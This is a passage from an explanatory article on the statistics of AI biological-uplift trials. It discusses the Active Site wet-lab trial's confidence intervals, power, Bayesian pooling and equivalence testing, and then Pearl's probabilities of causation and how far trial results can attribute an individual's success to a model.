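The usual textbook formula gives a slightly narrower interval for the difference, about −9 to +6 points. It assumes that estimates from repeated trials would follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only nine successes. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better. It first finds a separate interval for each arm, using a formula that works well near zero: 2.0% to 12.6% with models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. It then combines the distances between each arm's observed rate and the ends of its interval:

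upper limit = −1.4 + √[(12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²] ≈ +6.9

lower limit = −1.4 − √[(5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²] ≈ −9.9

The ratio interval is so wide that the models might have cut success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The difference interval is much more informative because it suggests that models would be unlikely to add more than about seven successes per 100 people in these conditions.

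Both intervals come from the same data. When few people succeed, the ratio is imprecise however many take part, but the difference is more precise, because two rates close to zero cannot be far apart. If half of each arm had succeeded, the ratio interval would have been far narrower, at about 0.73 to 1.37, and the difference interval almost twice as wide, at about 16 percentage points either way.

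The trial therefore provides good evidence against the models producing a large number of extra successes, but very little evidence about whether they could double a small chance of success. Doubling the observed control rate would add 6.6 percentage points, which is just inside the interval.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results came out, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) expected 12% of controls and 27% of people with models to complete the core tasks. METR reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk.

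The forecast of 12% for the controls was too high but within the control arm's interval. The forecast of 27% for people with models was more than twice the upper end of that arm's interval. The predicted difference of 15 points is well outside the trial's interval for the difference, but the predicted ratio, 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25, is inside the interval for the ratio. So the trial showed that the forecasters expected too many extra successes from the models, but it didn't show whether they were wrong about the ratio.

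The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of the group's forecasts of biological risk narrowed noticeably after its members saw the results and each other's answers. The forecasters may have copied one another as well as learned from the data, so their agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

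That second forecast depends heavily on the counts behind the fivefold result. A repeat with 25 successes against 5 would be a large change from 2025, but 5 successes against 1 would also be fivefold, even though people with models would have done about as well as they did the first time. METR's article avoids this ambiguity by discussing a possible future result as a difference of 15 points.

### How many people a trial needs

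A trial's power is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the model has an effect of a given size. Power depends on the size of the effect, the number of people and how common success is. Researchers therefore have to guess the success rates before they begin.

Hong and colleagues based their guesses on pilot simulations. For people without models, they assumed success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. If success at each task were independent, 13% of people would succeed at all three (0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42). They assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. For people with models, they assumed that 40.4% would succeed at all three. With these rates, a trial with about 75 people per arm would have had 90% power to detect the difference.

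The cell culture guess was almost exactly right, since 55% of controls succeeded. But only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. The plan depended on multiplying these rates together, so two bad guesses were enough to undermine it. At the forecasters' lower rates, the trial would already have needed about 115 people per arm.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the control group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

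An approximate formula shows how many people a better trial would need:

people per arm = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p and q are the two success rates. The value of a depends on the significance level, and is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% level that looks for effects in both directions. The value of b depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80%. To tell a success rate of 5% from one of 10%:

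(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

That is 430 people in each arm, or 860 in total, more than five times the size of the Active Site trial. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 22 successes in one arm and 43 in the other. An eight-week laboratory course for that many novices would be a very large undertaking. Choosing an outcome that more people can achieve, such as success on the separate tasks used in the previous studies, is usually cheaper than recruiting so many people, but the measurement is then further from the complete task.

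### Pooling the five tasks

Each laboratory task had too few successes, or too small a difference between the groups, to show much by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and updates that range with the data.

The statistical model treats every person's result on every task as a success or a failure. The chance of success depends on how hard the task is, how skilled the person is and whether the person had access to language models. The model includes skill because someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at others, so five results from one person are less informative than one result from each of five people.

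Next, the model assumes that the effects of language models on the five tasks are related without being identical. It pulls each task's estimate towards the average of them all, and pulls hardest where the task's own data are weakest. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose, on a scale where zero means no effect, that one task's own estimate is −0.2 and the average across tasks is +0.4. If the task's data are thin enough to get only 20% of the weight, then:

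pooled estimate = 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.28

The estimated effect is now positive for a task on which people with language models did slightly worse, because the estimate is partly based on results from the other tasks.

Finally, the researchers calculated risk ratios from thousands of simulated sets of values that fit both the data and the starting assumptions. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that interval. The raw ratio for the same outcome was 0.79, so using data from the individual tasks moved the estimate from below 1 to above it.

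The better-known figure of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, answers another question. It is a prediction for new people attempting a new, "typical" task of the same kind. Hong and colleagues put the probability that the ratio is above 1 at 85.5%, and say that the interval probably rules out effects larger than 2.62. (The raw ratio for the core sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence.)

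The pooled result is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but it depends on the assumption that the tasks have something in common, and five tasks are very few for estimating how much effects vary. The researchers compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The two versions that included personal skill scored about −310 and the two that did not scored about −363, where higher is better, so the data strongly support including skill. The data give little reason to prefer pooling, which barely changed the score (−309.0 with it and −310.8 without). The tasks may also seem to agree more than they should, because part of the lead in virus production may have carried over from cell culture.

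Hong and colleagues say openly that they devised this analysis after the fact, because so few people had completed the tasks. That doesn't make it wrong, but researchers who choose an analysis after seeing disappointing results have many options, and readers can't know which others they would have tried or reported if this one had been less interesting. Such an analysis can suggest what to look for in the next trial, but it can't replace the result of the main analysis they had committed to in advance. The 85.5% also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether this was the right model to use.

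### What "not significant" leaves open

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The p-value of 0.759 for Active Site's main outcome gives no sign of a benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

The invented trial shows how much a p-value depends on the number of people. With 12 successes out of 100 against 4 out of 100, Active Site's one-sided test gives p = 0.03, which is significant at the 5% level. With 3 out of 25 against 1 out of 25, the success rates are still 12% and 4%, but p = 0.30. A developer who ran the smaller trial could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the model appeared to triple people's chances of success. A developer who wanted a reassuring result would therefore have an incentive to run small trials.

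An equivalence test removes this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then try to reject the possibility that the true effect is at least that large. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, does this in both directions:

- Test 1 asks whether the data rule out an increase as large as the margin.
- Test 2 asks whether they rule out a decrease as large as the margin.

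If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval is within the margin on both sides. A small trial usually fails this check because its interval is wide, so an inconclusive result isn't mistaken for a finding of no effect. For a question about danger, only the first test is needed, since researchers don't have to rule out that the model made people worse at the task.

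For Active Site's main outcome, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval of about −8.3 to +5.4 points. The trial would have passed with a margin of 10 points and narrowly failed with a margin of 5. It would also have failed with a margin of a doubling in the success rate, because the data do not rule out a ratio of 2. Researchers therefore have to fix both the margin and the scale before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose the combination that gave the answer they wanted.

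Ruling out a smaller increase requires more participants. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, a trial needs about 235 people per arm to have 80% power to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points, and nearly 1,500 per arm to rule out an increase of 2 points.

Both Vaccaro and colleagues and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend equivalence tests for results that seem to show little or no effect, but they differ on how to test for an effect.

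### Which mistake is worse?

A trial can find an effect that does not exist (a false alarm) or miss a real one. Behavioural scientists have traditionally guarded more against false alarms, typically accepting a 5% chance of one but a 20% chance of missing the effect they are looking for.

Vaccaro and colleagues want safety researchers to reverse these priorities, because missing that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They propose at least 95% power at the 5% significance level, and only lenient corrections when a trial tests many outcomes. The guidelines put more weight on avoiding false alarms. They call for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, on the grounds that the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early mistakes could set bad precedents. They allow a less strict threshold for direct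 replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

With enough participants, researchers could satisfy both. These are the numbers needed in each arm to tell 5% from 10%:

| Significance level | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 430 | 715 |
| 0.005 | 730 | 1,090 |

With a fixed number of participants, though, reducing one type of error increases the other. A trial with 430 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the 0.05 level but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. Missing about half of such effects is a serious drawback in a trial meant to warn of danger, even if there are fewer false alarms.

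The demand for 95% power is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies only to effects of a chosen size. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. If 5% of controls succeed, detecting a rise to 25% with 95% power takes about 77 people per arm, almost exactly the size of the Active Site trial. A trial could meet their standard and still have little chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The required size also depends on how many controls succeed, so a target stated only as a ratio doesn't determine it. If only 1% of controls succeed, detecting a fivefold increase with the same power takes about 470 people per arm.

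Lenient corrections, in turn, raise the risk of false alarms. If a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 0.05 level and the model affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. At the 0.005 level, the chance is about 5%. Whether 40% is acceptable depends on how people respond to a false alarm. Running a second trial takes time and money, but withholding a useful model from medical researchers could do much more harm.

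The choice of standard affects which Active Site results count as significant. Hong and colleagues used the 0.05 level, tested only for a benefit and did not correct for testing several tasks, because they regarded each task as a separate skill. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02), which is significant by that standard but would not be by the guidelines'. The guidelines also recommend describing the strength of the evidence in words such as "suggestive" instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant. Zhang and colleagues' main result would easily meet either standard.

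The two proposals partly address different uses of a trial. A scientist claiming that a model increases people's abilities should have strong evidence, and a significance threshold of 0.005 is sensible for that. A developer deciding whether it can omit a safeguard should have strong evidence that the effect is small, and missing that threshold doesn't provide it. For the developer's decision, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than whether the result is significant.

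## Probabilities of causation and what a trial can say about them

In the invented trial, 12 of the 100 people with the model succeeded, and 4 of the 100 without it. The difference means the model helped eight people in every hundred, assuming it made nobody fail who would otherwise have succeeded. If bad advice did make some such people fail, the model must have helped more than eight.

Every participant belongs to one of four types, according to their two potential outcomes:

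| Type | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | Success | Success |
| Helped | Success | Failure |
| Hurt | Failure | Success |
| Fails either way | Failure | Failure |

("Hurt" means only that the model costs the person success at the task. If the task is dangerous, that is good news for everyone else.)

The success rate with the model is the share of people who succeed either way plus the share who are helped. The success rate without it is the share who succeed either way plus the share who are hurt. Subtracting one from the other gives the average effect:

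(succeed either way + helped) − (succeed either way + hurt) = helped − hurt

A trial estimates how many more people the model helps than it hurts, but not how many it helps. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 40% of patients would survive without a treatment and 60% with it. These rates would result if the treatment saved 20% of patients and harmed none, but also if it saved 50% and killed 30%. A bigger trial would measure both rates more precisely, but it still could not distinguish these cases, because we see each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it, not both.

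### Three probabilities

In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three quantities that depend on the number of people helped. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) works out how precisely different kinds of data can determine them. In the formulas below, Y is the result that actually happened, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom".

The probability of necessity (PN) is, among people who had the model and succeeded, the share who would have failed without it:

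PN = P( Y(0) = 0 | had the model, Y = 1 )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is, among people who lacked the model and failed, the share who would have succeeded with it:

PS = P( Y(1) = 1 | lacked the model, Y = 0 )

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all people who would succeed with the model and fail without it, which is the "helped" type in the table:

PNS = P( Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 )

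PN is the share of successes that depended on the model. PS is the share of people without a success so far who would succeed if they got access. Tian and Pearl suggest that a policy maker might want to use PS to judge the danger an exposure poses to people who are still healthy.

In a randomised trial, all three come from the same unknown number. Let p be the success rate with the model and q the success rate without it. Successes in the model arm are people who were helped or who succeed either way. Failures in the control arm are people whom the model would have helped or who fail either way. Since random assignment makes the mix of types the same in both arms, apart from chance:

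PNS = helped

PN = helped ÷ p

PS = helped ÷ (1 − q)

### The bounds from a randomised trial

Although a trial can't count the people helped, it does limit how many there can be. The share hurt cannot be larger than q, because everyone hurt would have succeeded without the model. It also can't be larger than 1 − p, because everyone hurt fails with the model. The share helped is the average effect plus the share hurt, so its largest possible value is the smaller of these two:

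p − q + q = p

p − q + (1 − p) = 1 − q

At the other end, the share helped is at least p − q, and it can't be negative. Together these limits give:

max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

Dividing all three parts by p gives the bounds on PN, and dividing by 1 − q gives the bounds on PS. Tian and Pearl showed that these bounds are "sharp", meaning nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

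In the invented trial, the number hurt could be anything from zero to four in every hundred. The two extremes look like this:

| Per 100 people | No one hurt | Four hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 4 | 0 |
| Helped | 8 | 12 |
| Hurt | 0 | 4 |
| Fail either way | 88 | 84 |
| PNS | 8% | 12% |
| PN | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 |
| PS | 8 ÷ 96 = 0.083 | 12 ÷ 96 = 0.125 |

Both columns produce 12 successes with the model and 4 without it. At least two-thirds of the people who succeeded with the model needed it, and possibly all of them did. But access would turn at most one in eight of the control arm's failures into successes. PN is high and PS is low because most people fail with or without the model, and those people are in the denominator of PS but not of PN.

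These ranges are calculated as if 12% and 4% were the true rates. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1 to 9, so the lower bound on PN could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.89. More participants would reduce that uncertainty, but even a million would only narrow PN to between 0.67 and 1.

### The Active Site counts

No published uplift trial appears to have reported PN, PS or PNS. Hong and colleagues report the usual differences and ratios. The ranges below are bounds calculated from their counts. They do not appear in the paper, and they ignore sampling error.

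| Outcome | With models | Without | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 1 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.14 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.19 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.37 to 1 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
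| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.06 |

For cell culture, 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 without them:

lower bound on PN = (0.688 − 0.553) ÷ 0.688 ≈ 0.20

upper bound on PN = (1 − 0.553) ÷ 0.688 ≈ 0.65

The upper bound is below 1 because success was common in both arms. If 69% of people succeed with the models and 55% succeed without them, at least 24% must succeed either way. So at least 24 of every 69 successes in the model arm, or about 35%, would have happened without the models. The lower bound is less secure because the 95% interval for the risk ratio includes 1, so the data are also compatible with a lower bound of zero.

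On the main outcome, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The four people who completed all three core tasks with models might all have needed them, or none might have. The trial tells us more about PNS, because the share of novices who completed the tasks because of the models can't exceed the share who completed them with the models. That share was 5.2%, or 12.6% at the top of its 95% interval.

The upper bound on PN will also be 1 for most hard tasks. It falls below 1 only if p and q add up to more than 100%, which is rare when the task stands in for building a weapon. If the risk ratio is large, a trial in which success is rare can show that the model was often necessary, but without further assumptions it can't show that the model was usually unnecessary.

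### If the model never hurts anyone

Monotonicity is the assumption that the model never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. It sets the number hurt to zero, and each range shrinks to its lower end. PNS becomes the risk difference, and PN depends only on the risk ratio (RR):

PN = (p − q) ÷ p = 1 − q ÷ p = 1 − 1 ÷ RR

A risk ratio of 2 gives a PN of 0.5, a ratio of 3 gives 0.67 and a ratio of 10 gives 0.9. PN does not depend on how common success is. If a model raised the success rate from 0.004% to 0.012%, PN would be 0.67, as in the invented trial, but PNS would be only 8 in 100,000.

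Epidemiologists have long used 1 − 1/RR under names such as "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl object to these names because the formula contains only observed frequencies. The formula measures how often the exposure was necessary only if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and the exposure never prevents the outcome. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the exposure could still prevent the outcome in some people.

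Monotonicity is a somewhat plausible assumption in uplift trials, because people in the model arm usually have the internet as well and can ignore the model and do whatever they would have done without it. The word "uplift" also encourages the assumption because it suggests improvement.

But a novice can ignore bad advice only if she recognises it, and even advice she rejects takes up time. In the laboratory studies, models recommended the wrong materials for cloning and described a button that did not exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used language models to estimate how AI would change each part of an attacker's chances, and the estimates occasionally showed a reduction because of the friction of using an AI tool. The medical trial described earlier is stronger evidence because it measured outcomes, and people with chatbots did worse at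 naming a relevant condition. Access can lower the average only if it hurts somebody, so monotonicity was false in that trial.

Wrongly assuming monotonicity can affect PN much more than PNS. In the invented trial, it could make PNS too low by at most 4 percentage points, because only 4% of people could succeed without the model and so be hurt by it. That error is always small for hard tasks. The error in PN can be much larger, since the true value could be 1 instead of 0.67. The formula 1 − 1/RR gives the lowest PN compatible with the two success rates, which is also the most reassuring, so a developer who reports it should call it a lower bound.

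### Luck and fixed types

Sorting people into four types treats each person's two results as settled in advance. Tian and Pearl say that their probabilities describe ignorance about fixed conditions. They think this assumption is reasonable for machines, roughly right for patients whose bodies change slowly, and less justified in an economy, where circumstances change quickly. A novice's results after eight weeks in a laboratory depend a good deal on luck, such as whether a culture gets contaminated on a particular day.

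Luck can break monotonicity even if the model improves everyone's chances. Suppose that all participants are equally able, each with a 12% chance of success with the model and a 4% chance without it, and that luck in one case has nothing to do with luck in the other. Then:

helped = 0.12 × 0.96 ≈ 11.5%

hurt = 0.88 × 0.04 ≈ 3.5%

PN = 11.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.96

The model has lowered nobody's chance of success, yet 3.5% of people would have succeeded by luck without it and failed by bad luck with it. The trial would give the same results if four people in every hundred were certain to succeed either way and the model enabled eight more to succeed, in which case PN would be 0.67. Which description is better depends on how much success depends on lasting ability.

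### Using what is known about skill

Success usually depends at least partly on ability, so someone who would succeed without the model is probably more likely than others to succeed with it. Wu and Wang report that assuming such a positive association is often reasonable and can tighten the bounds substantially. Under this assumption, the share of people who would succeed either way is at least p × q, its value if the two outcomes were unrelated. That lowers the upper bound on PN to 1 − q.

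In the invented trial the range becomes 0.67 to 0.96, which is not much of an improvement. For cell culture it becomes 0.20 to 0.45, so most of the people who succeeded with models would also have succeeded without them. The assumption is plausible for cell culture because scores on a reasoning test predicted success to a similar extent in both arms, although only the association in the internet arm was statistically significant on its own. The assumption could still fail if the model mainly helped weak participants and led strong ones to abandon good plans.

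Researchers can go further and show how PN varies with the strength of the association. If r is the correlation between the two potential outcomes, then:

succeed either way = p × q + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

With the invented trial's rates, PN is 0.96 if the correlation is 0, 0.80 if it is 0.3, and 0.67 if it is about 0.55, the highest possible value. No trial of this design can measure the correlation, but these figures show how PN depends on the value assumed.

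Information about participants, which statisticians call covariates, can narrow the range without any assumption about r. The method is to calculate the bounds on the number helped separately in each group of similar people and then add up the results. Suppose a test taken before the invented trial picks out ten especially able people in every hundred:

| Per 100 people in each arm | Succeed with the model | Succeed without it | Helped |
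|---|---|---|---|
| 10 able people | 9 | 4 | 5 to 6 |
| 90 others | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone | 12 | 4 | 8 to 9 |

Of the ten able people, nine succeed with the model and six fail without it, so the model can have helped at most six. None of the other 90 succeed without the model, so it must have helped all three of those who succeed with it. The lower bound on PN stays at 0.67, but the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.75, although the overall success rates are unchanged.

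Covariates can also raise the lower bound on PN if the model helps one group and hurts another. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, describe a treatment that raises the success rate from 10% to 40% in half the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. Overall success falls from 45% to 25%, but the treatment must help at least 30% of the first half, which is 15% of everyone. Since 25% of everyone succeeds with the treatment, PN is at least 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. The two overall rates alone would give a lower bound of zero.

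Researchers have to know which characteristics matter and measure them before assigning participants to groups. In the Active Site trial, the reasoning test came only at the end, and 127 of the 153 participants took it. Access to models probably didn't change anyone's reasoning ability, but it might have affected who stayed to take the test.

Each group also has to be large. In *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate that every group needs about 300 people from an experiment and another 300 who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. They simulated populations described by ten yes-or-no characteristics, which give 1,024 possible profiles. Even with 100,000 to 200,000 simulated records, about 99% of the profiles had too few people. They trained a neural network on the groups that were large enough and used it to predict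 the bounds for the rest, with an average error of about 0.03. This method suits very large datasets, but an uplift trial with 153 people would have no group large enough to train on.

### People who choose the model for themselves

A different source of information is people whom nobody assigned to anything. Tian and Pearl combine a randomised trial with observational data, which records what happened when people from the same population made their own choice. Among those who chose the model and succeeded:

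PN ≥ [P(success) − q] ÷ P(chose the model and succeeded)

PN ≤ [(1 − q) − P(did not choose it and failed)] ÷ P(chose the model and succeeded)

Here q still comes from the trial's control arm, and everything else comes from the observational data. A result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1.

Their example is an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. Under monotonicity, these rates would give a PN of only 0.125. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 who took it died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. Since 28 died among those who did not take it, neither of the two who died after taking it would have died otherwise,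 so PN is 1. The trial data alone could not show that the patients who would have died anyway had all avoided the drug.

Tian and Pearl chose their numbers to make the contrast as large as possible, and in an uplift study the correction could easily go the other way. Take 1,000 people like those in the invented trial and let them choose. Suppose that 500 use the model, of whom 50 succeed, and 500 do without it, of whom 10 succeed. The trial's control arm implies that 40 of the 1,000 would succeed if nobody had the model. Ten of those are the successful non-users, so the other 30 must be among the people who chose the model. At most 30 of the 50 successful users would have succeeded anyway, and at least 20 needed the model:

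PN ≥ (0.06 − 0.04) ÷ 0.05 = 0.4

The upper bound is still 1, because all 30 might be among the users who failed. Under monotonicity, PN would be exactly 0.4. This is lower than the trial's 0.67 because these users were more able than average and needed the model less.

The same data provide a rough test of monotonicity. If the model never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it, the success rate among people who choose freely whether to use it must lie between the two rates in the trial. The 6% in this example is consistent with monotonicity because it lies between 4% and 12%. A rate outside that range would mean that the model makes some people fail or that the two studies drew on different populations. Passing the test doesn't prove monotonicity, since the rate could also fall within the range if the model made a few people fail.

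Data from outside the trial will rarely come from the same population attempting the same dangerous task. Researchers could solve this by adding a third arm to the trial, in which participants choose whether to use the model. Random assignment would make the people given this choice similar, on average, to those in the other arms. This design requires a larger trial, and participants in a paid study may still choose differently than they would outside it.

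### Repeated attempts by the same person

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten novices answered many biology questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. This design comes closer to observing both potential outcomes because it measures each person's success rate with and without the model. If Ben answers 90% of one kind of question correctly with the model and 20% without it, the model helps him on between 70% and 80% of those questions, and his PN is between 0.78 and 0.89. The design in effect makes each person a separate group with its own covariates.

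The bounds are especially tight for someone who almost always fails without the model, because they have hardly any successes that access could turn into failures. The method also shows whether some people do consistently worse with access, which a comparison of two separate groups can hide.

It works only if the questions are similar enough to be interchangeable and little learning carries over from one to the next. Each person also has to make enough attempts to estimate their success rates reliably. That is practical for short written questions but not for an eight-week laboratory project, which hardly anyone could repeat 20 times. Wu and Wang also describe recent work that combines several experiments to recover the full mix of types, without assuming monotonicity, when the outcomes fall into a few categories.

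### Estimating the bounds from a small sample

Dividing participants into small groups can make the estimated lower bound too high. The bound counts groups where the model seems to help but replaces negative results with zero. Chance alone will make the model look helpful in some small groups, and no negative results remain to offset these.

Suppose a model has no effect and everyone has a 10% chance of success. If researchers split a large trial into many groups, each with 20 people per arm, the estimated lower bound on PN will average about 0.37 when it should be zero. A careless analyst could therefore report that a useless model was necessary for more than a third of successes.

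Zhang, Wang and Miao developed a way to estimate these bounds and put a confidence interval around PN itself. They fit the success rates on one part of the data and calculate the bounds on another, so that the same chance pattern doesn't count twice. Their method relies on a "margin condition", which requires that few people belong to groups where the treatment's effect is close to zero. (It also requires that few belong to groups where the two success rates add up to almost exactly 100%.)

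An uplift trial may well violate that condition, because the model may do nothing for most novices, which is the result a developer would hope for. Zhang, Wang and Miao suggest using broader groups to avoid near-zero effects, although this widens the bounds and doesn't help if the model has no effect in any of those groups. For a small trial, it would be safer to publish the simple bounds from the two overall success rates, with the confidence intervals of those rates, than to claim a narrower range from many subgroups.

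### Outcomes that are scores

PN, PS and PNS require a clear success or failure, but graders give written plans a score, as the experts did in Gupta and colleagues' study. Researchers could count every plan above a pass mark as a success, but this discards information, and the resulting probabilities may depend on the mark they choose.

Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) use two marks instead of one in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*. Their version of PN is the share of people with a high score under the treatment who would have had a low score without it. With a high mark of 60 and a low mark of 40, PN is the share of people scoring at least 60 with the model who would have scored below 40 without it.

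Suppose that 30% of people score at least 60 with the model and 20% score at least 40 without it. Even if everyone in the second group is also in the first, the other 10% of people who score at least 60 with the model would score below 40 without it. Among people who score at least 60 with the model, the share who would score below 40 without it is therefore at least 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33, and at most 1.

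Monotonicity, which here means that the model never lowers anyone's score, no longer gives an exact value. It implies that the 10% who would score at least 60 without the model are among the 30% who do so with it, which lowers the upper bound to 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. But it doesn't determine how many of the people who would score between 40 and 60 without the model would reach 60 with it. If researchers set both marks at 60, that uncertainty disappears and monotonicity again gives an exact value, 1 − 10 ÷ 30 = 0.67.

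Chaoge and colleagues also discuss earlier work on outcomes with ordered levels, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Researchers there obtained exact answers by assuming that the treatment raises nobody by more than one level and lowers nobody. This assumption is stronger than monotonicity, and a chatbot might violate it by turning a blank page into a competent plan. Chaoge and colleagues prefer to assume only that people who would do well without the treatment tend to do well with it, and to report how the range changes as that tendency gets stronger.

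## Population frequencies and claims about a single case

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many more people would succeed at a dangerous task if they had access to the model. After an attack, a court might ask whether the attacker would have failed without it. An uplift trial provides good evidence on the first question but much weaker evidence on the second.

The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes between the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". In *The Probability of Causation* (2017), Dawid, Musio and Murtas give the example of a woman with a headache. While she is deciding whether to take aspirin, she can rely on a trial in which 30% of people recovered with it and 12% without it. Once she has taken the aspirin and recovered, she knows both events and is asking how they are related. The trial implies only that the probability that she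 would not have recovered without the aspirin is between 0.6 and 1. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study". Dawid, Musio and Fienberg complain in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) that his warning has largely gone unheeded.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, divide questions about individuals into four kinds. Here they are for Carl, an invented attacker:

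| Kind | Question |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Carl has the model. Will he succeed? |
| Backcasting | Carl succeeded. Did he have the model? |
| Decision | Should people like Carl get the model? |
| Attribution | Carl had the model and succeeded. Would he have failed without it? |

Backcasting, which estimates whether a successful person had the model, is easy to confuse with attribution, which estimates whether the model made the difference. Suppose equal numbers of people attempt a task with and without the model, and succeed at the invented trial's rates of 12% and 4%. Of every 16 successes, 12 come from people with the model, so the chance that an unidentified successful person had it is 75%. If the model never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it, 4 of those 12 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference is therefore 8 in 16, or 50%.

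Courts draw a similar line between general causation (whether an exposure can cause the harm at all) and specific causation (whether it did so in a particular case). Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court found no proof of general causation at the three lower doses and left the question open for the highest. It also ruled that neither of the two women chosen as test cases could establish specific causation. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues point out in *Differential Etiology* that the evidence on general causation comes from studies of groups, while a court has to decide about an individual. An uplift trial is also a study of groups, so it provides evidence on general causation.

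### Why 0.67 is not Carl's probability

If the model never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it, the probability of necessity (PN) in the invented trial is 0.67. Suppose Carl used the same model for the same task and succeeded. The trial's PN alone does not establish a 67% chance that he would have failed without the model.

That would be right if the only thing anyone knew about Carl was that he was one of the trial's 12 successful model users, picked at random. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* states the general condition: a group's figure applies to an individual whom someone has drawn at random from that group. Any further information about Carl may put him in a different group. The previous section imagined a test that picked out ten especially able people in every hundred, and the answer for Carl depends on whether he is one of them:

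| What is known about Carl | Comparable successes with the model | Of these, needed the model | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that he succeeded with the model | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| He is also one of the able people | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |
| He is also one of the others | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The PN of 0.67 is an average of the two groups' PNs, weighted by how many successes each group had, and neither group has that value itself. Gonçalves (2025), in *Probabilities of causation and post-infection outcomes*, finds the same pattern in a hypothetical vaccine trial. Among unvaccinated people who end up in hospital, the overall probability that vaccination would have kept them out is 0.56. That probability is 0.43 for those who would have caught the infection anyway and 1 for those who caught it only because they were unvaccinated.

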